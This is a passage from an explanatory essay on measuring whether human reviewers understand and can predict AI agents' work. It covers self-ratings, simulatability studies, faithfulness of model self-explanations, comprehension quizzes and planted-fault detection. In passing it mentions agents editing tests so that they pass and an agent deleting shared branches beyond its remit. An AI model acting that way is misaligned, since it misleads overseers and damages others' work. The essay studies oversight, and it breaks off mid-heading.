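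Wilson notes that participants gave all their final ratings on one page, which may have led them to compare the items. In her own experiment, people rated twelve devices and explained six of them, and their ratings fell even more for the devices they hadn't explained. Roeder's earlier doctoral dissertation found a smaller fall for unexplained items, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. When Wilson brought people back a week later, part of the fall had lasted, including for devices they had never seen in the experiment.

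These results have at least two possible explanations. Explaining one thing badly may simply shake people's confidence, or they may reasonably infer that they understand other things less well too. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper has good reason to doubt that she can explain a lock. Either way, she can lower her rating for a device without having learned anything about it. If a reviewer struggles to explain one pull request and then rates her understanding of ten others lower, the new ratings won't show which of the ten she has misunderstood.

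Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average on a retest. This would be a problem if researchers selected only highly rated items, because some of those ratings would have been high by chance. It is a less convincing explanation for a fall in a whole group's average, since chance should also make some people rate themselves too low at first and higher later.

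Even a fall that comes entirely from noticing gaps does not measure understanding. Let u be how well a reviewer really understands a change, on the same scale as her ratings. Let b₁ be the amount by which she overrates herself before explaining it, and b₂ the amount afterwards. If explaining the change does not alter how well she understands it, the fall in her rating is

(u + b₁) − (u + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

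A reviewer's real understanding, u, cancels out when her second rating is subtracted from her first, so the drop doesn't measure how much she understands. Suppose one reviewer rates herself 7, tries to explain the change and drops to 5, while another rates herself 2 both times. If both final ratings are accurate, only the first reviewer overestimated her understanding, but she still understands the change much better. A company that chose the reviewer whose rating fell least would choose the one who understands less.

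The second rating may also be wrong. A reviewer who has struggled to put her thoughts into words may underrate what she knows, and one who has written a fluent but mistaken explanation may see no reason to lower her rating. To find out whether the rating is accurate, someone has to score the explanation against the facts or compare the reviewer's confidence with how often she is right.

Self-ratings carry some information. When people try to draw the missing parts of a bicycle, those who rate their knowledge higher make fewer mistakes on average, but the link is only moderate. A manager could reasonably believe a reviewer who says "I don't understand this", since the reviewer has little to gain from saying it falsely and it is a reason to ask for help. "I understand this" needs a test, which for the payment change could be a single question about what happens if the bank takes the money and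 the confirmation never arrives.

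## Can the reviewer predict what the system will do?

A tester can ask a reviewer what the payment software does when the bank's confirmation never arrives, then run the software to check her answer. Researchers ask the same kind of question about AI models. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output for a given input before seeing it.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two forms of the test, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim outlined in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. For the agent that resolved the merge conflict, a tester would show the developer a conflict in another file and ask which version the agent will keep. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output and predicts what the system would do if the input changed. The tester would return to the original conflict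 and ask what the agent would have done if the newer version, not the older one, had called the removed endpoint.

An agent that checks which version still works will switch to the older one on the altered conflict, while one that always keeps the newer version will break the program. The tester can run the agent to see whether the developer predicted correctly.

### Scoring the predictions

Most experiments use prediction to find out whether an explanation helps. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the design in symbols. Let x be the original input, y the system's output, x′ the altered input and e the explanation. The person, P, makes two predictions:

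first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

Only the explanation differs, so the measure of its value is the change in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the developer predicts 12 of 20 choices correctly before reading the agent's explanations and 15 of 20 afterwards, her accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, a gain of 0.15. The gain reflects how much the explanations helped more than how well she understands the agent. A colleague who already knows the agent well might get 19 right both times, for a gain of zero. An organisation should therefore use the gain to decide whether to show explanations, and accuracy to judge whether a reviewer understands the agent.

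Accuracy can be misleading too, because some systems are easy to predict. If a system says yes 90% of the time, a person who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. The usual remedy is a correction for guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the accuracy a person would get by always giving the most common answer. Here the base rate is 90%, so 93% accuracy scores (0.93 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.3. Always predicting yes scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

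The formula follows from assuming that a reviewer knows the answer in a share k of cases and gives the most common answer in the rest, where she is right at the base rate, b. Her accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)b, and solving for k gives (a − b) / (1 − b). The score of 0.3 means that she did as well as someone who knew the answer in 30% of cases and gave the most common answer in the rest. This interpretation is rough, because real people also use hunches and half-remembered rules.

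The corrected score is also unreliable when the base rate is high. With 100 questions, 93% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.10 makes that 0.26 on the corrected scale, so someone who knows nothing could easily score 0.3. A tester can avoid this by choosing questions for which the system says yes about half the time. The score then no longer measures how often the reviewer would be right in an ordinary week, but it is a much clearer test of whether she knows anything about the system.

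Understanding is also harder to measure when the system is usually right. If the agent picks the right version in 90% of conflicts, an experienced developer can predict its choice 90% of the time just by working out the right one herself. She would predict none of its mistakes, which are what review is supposed to catch. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so anyone who always predicted the correct answer would score 50%.

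### Explanations of simpler models

Hase and Bansal had 32 undergraduates test five ways of explaining models' outputs. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The explanations did not cover the new inputs. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted what the model would do with the altered version. They then predicted again with an explanation of the original output. The alteration changed the model's answer half the time.

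Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted the model's answer about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income. Two methods clearly helped, each in one setting. LIME, which estimates how much each word or fact pushed the model towards its answer, raised accuracy on income by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. A method that compared each input with a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 10 points, with a similar margin of error. For every other combination, Hase and Bansal could not tell the change from zero.

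Even the two successes are somewhat uncertain. The paper makes twenty such comparisons, and if no explanation helped, about one would still pass its significance threshold by chance. The students also answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain might come from seeing the questions again. But the margins of error are wide enough that the methods that seemed to fail might also have modest benefits.

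An explanation of one answer may not help people predict the next. In one case, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". One method explained the original answer with a rule that applies when "bittersweet" is present, so students couldn't use it to predict the new answer. Similarly, if an agent says "I kept the newer version because the older one called a removed endpoint", the developer still doesn't know what the agent will do when both versions work.

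The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether the students then answered correctly. On film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't prove there is no link, but it gives an organisation no reason to choose explanations by asking reviewers which ones they like.

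*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a better chance to learn. Its 173 participants guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review and watched the model's answer change as they typed. Some also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model, but only in training examples and after they had guessed.

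One of the models was linear, meaning it gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Participants who saw the weights predicted the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. That difference could well be chance, even though researchers often regard linear models as easy to interpret. Explanations of BERT, a more complex language model, did not reliably help either. These figures include guesses from the start of the session, when participants had barely seen the model, so they may understate what people had learned by the end.

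A person can know that a model adds up weights and still be unable to work out its answer. Arora and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) on models that estimated property prices. People could predict the estimates of a linear model that used two facts about a property, but not those of one that used eight. They failed to correct either model's mistakes.

Arora and colleagues' participants did better when they had to change the model's answer. Those who had trained with the weights lowered the linear model's confidence in its answer by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for those who had trained without them. With BERT, the most useful aid was a combination of highlights and a list of influential words, from a simpler model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. Participants reversed BERT's answer in 32% of test reviews if they had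 seen this aid, and in 12% if they had seen no explanations.

People who can hardly predict a model may still know some ways to influence it. If understanding a model includes being able to control it, a prediction test alone will miss part of that understanding. A developer may be unable to say which version an agent will keep in an unfamiliar file, but know that adding "check that every endpoint still exists" to the request prevents a common mistake. A tester could ask her to rewrite a request so that the agent avoids an error, then run the new request.

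### When language models explain themselves

The explanations in these experiments were mostly scores and highlighted words. Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but may also fail to describe what the model will do next.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered no. The explanation gave sensible background about Morocco but would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

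Chen and colleagues measure two properties of such explanations. They generate follow-up questions and ask people which answers the explanation implies, setting aside any question for which it implies none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. Generality measures how varied those six questions are:

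generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. The first statement is false, but that doesn't affect its precision as long as the model answers as if it were true.

On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and the older GPT-3.5's about 77%. Chen and colleagues consider this low because there were only two possible answers. They didn't measure how well people predicted the models without explanations, so the figures don't show how much the explanations helped. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). People agreed with each other about plausibility much more (0.39), so random disagreement is unlikely to account for the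 result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, January 2026). For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

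With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain was roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and in two of the seven groups of questions accuracy stayed level or fell. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and AI judges is therefore too strong for the people. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and Roth acknowledge that the improvement was modest and uneven, and that the small sample makes small effects hard to detect.

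The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question. They didn't help when the alteration changed something the explanation hadn't mentioned, and sometimes a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions. When the alteration reversed an assumption in the original question, volunteers were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the volunteers seem to have misunderstood GPT-4 rather than just lacked information about it.

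Newer models may give more useful explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of related cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

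This measure has the same form as the correction for guessing, but uses accuracy before the explanation instead of the base rate. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

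All the predictors in that experiment were AI models, so the results show that the explanations contained useful information, but not that people would have used it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations help predict unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what a reviewer has to anticipate. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI predictors. After extra training, the models gave confident and specific explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

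### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A person can also predict a system correctly without understanding it, most simply by finding the answer in the explanation. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown the explanation for the item they are asked about can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and prediction. In code review, a tester would make this mistake by asking the reviewer what the agent did with a file while the agent's summary was still on the screen.

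Reviewers may also rely on a pattern that usually holds. Suppose the agent keeps whichever version works, and in 18 of 20 test conflicts that is the newer one. A developer who believes the agent always keeps the newer version will score 90%, but she would score zero on a test made up only of conflicts in which the newer version is broken. Her rule may be good enough for predicting what the agent will do on a normal day, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the agent can merge its own changes, because that decision depends on what the agent does in unusual cases.

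Writing such questions takes some knowledge of the mistakes people are likely to make, and the questions can stray too far from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so a person can't predict the model's answer without knowing what weight it would give for one. A wrong prediction would be weak evidence that she had misunderstood the explanation.

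Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found both leaks and shortcuts when AI models did the predicting. They asked language models to predict how a second model would sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. Half of the second model's outputs were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. But predictors scored above 70% on several sets of texts when given only the category names and no examples of the second model's behaviour. To reach 70%, a predictor has to match at least 40% of the second model's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts were probably hard for both models. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

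Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", a method earlier work had used to make predictors rely on the explanations. They included a sham explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. It scored higher than every real explanation they tested, although it contained nothing about how the model made its decisions.

People can take similar shortcuts. If a reviewer and an agent both overlook the same rare kind of failure, she may predict the agent's mistake correctly only because she would have made it too. To detect this, a tester could ask her, for each question, both what the agent will do and what it should do. If her two answers never differ, she is probably solving the task herself and assuming that the agent will do the same.

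### AI models in place of people

Tests with people cost money and are hard for other researchers to repeat, so many researchers now use AI models as stand-ins. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) examine whether fourteen models that handle both text and images can stand in for human participants in evaluating explanations. They expect tests with models to complement research with people, not replace it.

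Evidence on whether AI stand-ins behave like people is mixed. On the yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human participants almost as well as the participants agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues' participants passed a qualifying exam and had to state only what the explanation implied, while Hong and Roth's volunteers could guess however they liked. Reviewers at work are probably more like the volunteers.

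AI judges also gained much more from explanations than people did. In Hong and Roth's tests, a stronger judge improved by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one by about 31, while people improved by 2. The judges saw explanations from three models and the people saw only GPT-4's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company that tested its explanations only on AI judges could have expected them to help its human reviewers much more than they would.

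An AI stand-in can show that an explanation contains enough information to predict an agent. But even one that matched the average person perfectly would not show whether a particular reviewer, such as a developer with twenty pull requests waiting, had taken that information in. Stand-ins are more useful for preparing the test. If an AI model can answer a question without seeing anything about how the agent behaves, a person may be able to as well, and the tester should look for a harder question.

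### What to predict about a long task

Nearly all these experiments used questions with a handful of possible answers. An agent that spends an hour on a coding task might write thousands of lines in any of many acceptable ways, and even its developers could not predict them word for word. For open-ended outputs such as summaries, Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out. The fakes must differ from the real output in a way the explanation covers. For example, if the explanation is that the agent avoids adding new software libraries, the fakes should add them.

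When a reviewer has to pick the real output from four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so 60% accuracy becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47, after correcting for guessing. This format can test predictions of long outputs, but reviewers may recognise the real one by its style. A tester could reduce that problem by having the agent that wrote the real output also write the fakes, under different instructions.

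A reviewer could also predict particular facts about what the agent will do. The predictors in *Would this change your answer?* judged yes-or-no claims about a model's behaviour instead of guessing its whole output. Before an agent starts, a developer could predict whether it will edit files outside the folder she named, or change a test to make it pass. For the agent asked to "clean up old branches", the useful question would have been whether it would delete branches on the shared server. A user could have answered that without foreseeing every command, and one who wrongly answered no would have learned something important.

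Agents also vary from one run to the next. Suppose an agent edits the tests in 80% of runs on half of its tasks and in 20% of runs on the other half. Always predicting yes gives 50% accuracy. A developer who knows exactly which tasks are which will still be right only 80% of the time, because no one can predict the remaining variation. If she scores 70%, she has covered two thirds of the distance between guessing and the best possible result:

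(0.70 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67

To find that ceiling, a tester has to run the agent several times on each task. Mayne and colleagues did this for two of their models and estimated that explanations could at best have closed 78% and 91% of the gap to perfect prediction. They closed about 35% for both, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall. Repeated runs of a long task can be expensive, which is a reason to test on a few questions that bear directly on whether to approve the work. The results also apply only to the version of the agent tested. After an update, a developer who knew how the old version behaved may confidently predict things the new one no longer does.

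## Can the reviewer explain the work without help?

A reviewer may predict an agent's behaviour well but be unable to explain how the code it wrote works. A tester can check this by taking away the reviewer's AI assistant and asking her to explain the code. People tend to rate their own understanding lower after being asked for an explanation, but the tester also needs to know whether the explanation is right.

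The online shop's payment change might come down to five lines of Python:

```
1  key = new_id()
2  for attempt in range(3):
3      reply = bank.charge(order.total, key)
4      if reply.confirmed:
5          break
```

The program creates an identifier, sends the bank up to three requests to charge the customer, and stops once the bank confirms. A closed question, such as "Which line checks whether the payment went through?", has one short correct answer. The answer here is line 4, and a reviewer can find it by looking for the word "confirmed".

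To answer an open question, the reviewer has to give reasons and consequences. For example, why does the program create the identifier before the loop, and what would break if somebody moved line 1 inside it? All the attempts now share one identifier, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. With line 1 inside the loop, each attempt would carry a new one, and the customer could pay three times if the confirmations got lost. This isn't written anywhere in the code, and the faulty version would still pass a simple test in which the bank confirms at once.

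### Turning an answer into a score

Closed questions are quick to mark, but people can sometimes work out the answers from the quiz itself. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in a pilot for a trial of AI assistance, participants scrolled between questions to work out answers from code shown elsewhere in the quiz. The researchers then spread the questions over several pages. One way to check for this problem is to give the quiz to people who have never seen the code. If they do better than chance, the wording is helping them.

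For an open question, the tester needs a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. An answer to the payment question could earn one point each for saying that all the attempts share an identifier, mentioning the lost confirmation, and mentioning the repeated charge. "It makes the payment more secure" would earn nothing, however well phrased. The tester should write the rubric before reading any answers, so that an impressive one doesn't change the standard.

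Two people should mark each answer separately, but their raw agreement can make the marking look more reliable than it is. If each marker passes 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this in the same way as the correction for guessing, with chance agreement as the base rate. If two markers with these pass rates agree on 91% of answers, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

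In an oral examination, the tester can ask about whatever the first answer left out. One teacher in *Exploring Teacher-Chatbot Interaction and Affect in Block-Based Programming* (2026) would check pupils' grasp of chatbot-written code by asking, "How did you do that?" But oral examinations take time. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, considered interviewing developers about code they had just written. Their largest session had 24 people, so two interviewers spending ten minutes per person would have needed two hours after each of the two tasks.

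The researchers instead had OpenAI's o1 model write questions about each person's code, which the participants answered in writing. They discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions. Some were trivial because a comment in the code contained the answer. Others asked why the developer had made a choice that the instructions had dictated. A "why" question about an agent's code can be unfair in the same way if the agent left no record of its reasons and the code doesn't reveal them.

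Two researchers checked every mark without knowing who had used AI, and they disagreed on only seven answers. That is reassuring, but the second researcher checked the first's marks, which usually produces more agreement than marking from scratch.

### A quiz on a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects such scores. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them AI help. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The AI group could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write a complete solution on request.

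Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, and participants had to find errors, say what code does and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they didn't want people to lose points for syntax errors.

The AI group averaged about 50%. The group without AI averaged about 65% or 67%, depending on whether one uses the paper's gap of 4.15 out of 27 points (15 percentage points) or its other figure of 17%. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

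The AI group's weaker understanding came with little measurable gain in speed. They finished in about 23 minutes on average, versus 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

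The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill closest to a reviewer's job. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the developers by how they had used the assistant.

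| Use of the AI assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
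| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve developers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so the whole loss came from them.

The developers in the first row worked much like those who left everything to the AI, except that they asked about the code afterwards. A reviewer could do the same with an agent's finished work. But only two developers did this, and they did it by choice. Someone who is curious or already knows the subject may both ask more questions and do better on the quiz. In its own account of the trial, Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that how people used AI caused the differences in scores.

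People may use AI on a test even when told not to, so a company that emails its reviewers a comprehension quiz may end up scoring their AI assistants' answers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

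### Questions about one's own code

A person can know a library well and still not understand a particular program written with it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 54 computer science students about code they had just submitted. Each student had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses, on a five-by-five board where each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

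The students didn't know that twelve questions would follow. Six tested recall, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in their code. For the other six, students saw a snippet and had to say what it was for, or how the website would change if someone altered it.

People who used the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did worse on both kinds of recall question and on questions about what the code was for, but not clearly worse on questions about how the website would change.

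That exception matters because questions about changes come closest to testing whether someone knows how the parts of a program depend on each other. Part of the overall gap may reflect memory, and a reviewer who can reopen the file has little need to remember which of two equivalent snippets it contains. But memory can't easily explain the gap on questions about a snippet's purpose, since those questions also displayed the code. Perhaps the students could work out the effect of a change from general knowledge of web programming, while the purpose of a snippet depended on the rest of the program. Each student answered at most three questions of each kind, which is too few to settle this.

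The scores were somewhat related to practical skill. In a second task, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their websites, using only the chatbot for help. Those who had scored higher on the questions tended to do better, as did those who started with a more accurate website. The students who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less well, and they ended up not much ahead of the others.

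Some students in the agent group checked the agent's edits more carefully than others. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending another prompt. The more careful students had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand (71% versus 60%), which may explain part of the difference. They still scored below the average for students who used the chatbot.

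Martin-Lopez and colleagues compared open and closed questions. Their 69 participants (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) each worked on one programming task with AI and one without. They then had 20 minutes to answer questions about their code, which they could look at while they answered. The median score for task completion was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. But the median share of correct answers was lower with AI, at 87.5% compared with 100%.

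For most tasks, the closed questions asked which line did something, and the open ones asked about the program's logic or the developer's reasons. Martin-Lopez and colleagues report the effect of AI as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. AI use multiplied the odds by 0.45 on open questions and by 0.61 on closed ones. That person's accuracy would fall to about 80% on open questions and 85% on closed ones.

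Only the effect on open questions was statistically significant, but the data don't show that AI harms answers to open questions more than answers to closed ones. Both effects were in the same direction, and the effect on closed questions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.09). A rough comparison that treats the two effects as independent gives a ratio of 0.45 / 0.61, or about 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.8. This interval is compatible with AI doing more harm on open questions, more on closed ones, or the same on both.

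The mix of tasks complicates the comparison further. Twelve master's students wrote or repaired tests for existing programs, and all their questions were open because closed questions about test code had proved too easy. By my count of the design, these students account for about 30% of the open questions and none of the closed ones. On one of their tasks, the students who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, and those who worked without it answered 93% correctly. The larger effect on open questions may partly reflect how much of that task the AI could do.

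Results from smaller trials are less consistent. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that Alakmeh and colleagues, in a trial of 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that, in the same trial, participants who let the AI steer them were worse at explaining their work and applying what they knew elsewhere. Both descriptions can be true if the others in the AI group did well, which would also fit the split that Shen and Tamkin found.

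### People who review code they did not write

Nearly everyone in these trials answered questions about work they had made or a library they had just used, so the results are limited evidence about reviewers. The people without an agent wrote most of their own code, which forced them to make decisions that a reader can skip. A reviewer doesn't write the code, whether its author is an agent or a colleague. The agent's users may have scored low because people learn more by writing code than by reading it, so their scores may not show that AI help makes a reviewer understand less.

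To find out whether AI summaries help reviewers understand code, researchers would have to give all the reviewers the same finished change, provide an AI summary to half of them, and then ask everyone to explain the change without help. The summary could help by pointing reviewers to the lines that matter, or it could satisfy them before they have read the code.

The trials also used small tasks, allowing at most 75 minutes for the coding, and tested people soon afterwards. An engineer may have to explain a change months later, when it fails. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closer to this by giving undergraduates unaided tests immediately after they studied an unfamiliar topic and again a week later. Students also made up all of Balepur and colleagues' sample and about two thirds of Martin-Lopez and colleagues'. An experienced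 reviewer might need less help to understand five lines of payment code, but she might also be quicker to assume that she understands them.

### Recited explanations

A reviewer's explanation can earn a high score for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Markers may be generous to a fluent speaker, which a strict rubric helps prevent. A quiz on details rewards a good memory, so the tester can let the reviewer keep the code in front of her, as Martin-Lopez and colleagues did, but take away the agent's summary and any comments that contain the answers.

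An explanation repeated from the agent's summary is harder to detect. If the summary included the sentence "All retries share one identifier, so a lost confirmation can't cause a second charge," a reviewer who memorised it could earn all three points on the rubric without being able to follow the code. She would have learned something true and useful, but the tester couldn't tell whether she knew anything else.

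Follow-up questions can show the difference if they change the case so that the memorised sentence no longer gives the answer. For the payment code, a tester could ask about two situations:

- The bank takes the money, but the shop's server crashes before the confirmation arrives. After restarting, the server runs all five lines again for the same order. Can the customer pay twice?
- A customer deliberately places two separate orders for the same amount. Will the bank mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first?

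The customer can pay twice in the first situation, because line 1 creates a new identifier when the program runs again. In the second, the bank will accept both payments, because each order gets its own identifier. Someone who remembers only that the identifier prevents duplicate charges is likely to get both wrong. To answer correctly, she has to know that the bank compares identifiers, not orders or amounts, and that line 1 creates a new one each time it runs.

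Someone who guesses on these two yes-or-no questions has a one in four chance of getting both right, so the tester should also ask for reasons. The tester should supply any outside facts the answers depend on. A reviewer may fully understand the code but be unable to say what happens if the shop retries a month later, because they don't know how long the bank stores identifiers.

The follow-up questions also have to be new to the reviewer. If a team always asks about the server crash, agents' summaries will soon cover it and reviewers will learn that answer too. But someone who can answer a wide range of unfamiliar questions has understood the code, even if she learned it all from an AI. Proposals for oral audits in AI laboratories depend on examiners who can think of such questions on the spot. When examiners improvise, one may give more hints than another, so reviewers should all face some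 of the same changed cases.

Other reviewers understand more than they can say, especially if they have to explain themselves in a second language or in front of a manager. Follow-up questions give them another chance, but some will do better with a practical task that requires no explanation. A tester could ask such a reviewer to write an automated test that passes now and fails if somebody moves line 1 into the loop. The reviewer would have to simulate a bank that takes the money without confirming it, then check that the next request carries the same identifier.

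## Can the reviewer find a mistake that was put there on purpose?

A tester can move line 1 of the payment code into the loop and send the result for review. Because she knows the change is faulty, she can check the reviewer's verdict without waiting for a customer to pay twice. Airports have tested security staff in a similar way for at least twenty years, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. But the tester also has to count how often the reviewer rejects sound work.

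### Hits, misses and false alarms

Rejecting a faulty item is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a sound item is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty items a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items she rejects. A tester needs both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Researchers combine them in a measure called sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each item and rejects it if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Her suspicion of sound items follows a bell curve. Her suspicion of faulty items follows a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

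To calculate it, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If suspicion centres on 0 for sound items and on d' for faulty ones, and the reviewer's threshold is c, then

z(false-alarm rate) = −c

z(hit rate) = d' − c

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the threshold:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

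Two reviewers who are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work should therefore have the same d', even if one rejects far more work.

The two reviewers each approved 97% of 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous. One rejected prompts at random, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same on average, and her d' is 0. The careful reviewer caught all five dangerous prompts, but z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%, so d' can't be calculated without a correction. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) uses a common one, which adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. The careful reviewer's hit rate becomes 5.5/6 and the false-alarm rate becomes 25.5/996, which give a d' of about 3.3.

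The remedy can mislead when there are few faulty items. If five of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a person who approves them all would have a hit rate of 0.5/6, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/996 and a d' of about 1.9, although she has shown no ability to recognise danger. A tester should plant many more than five mistakes before relying on d'.

### One dangerous command in a session

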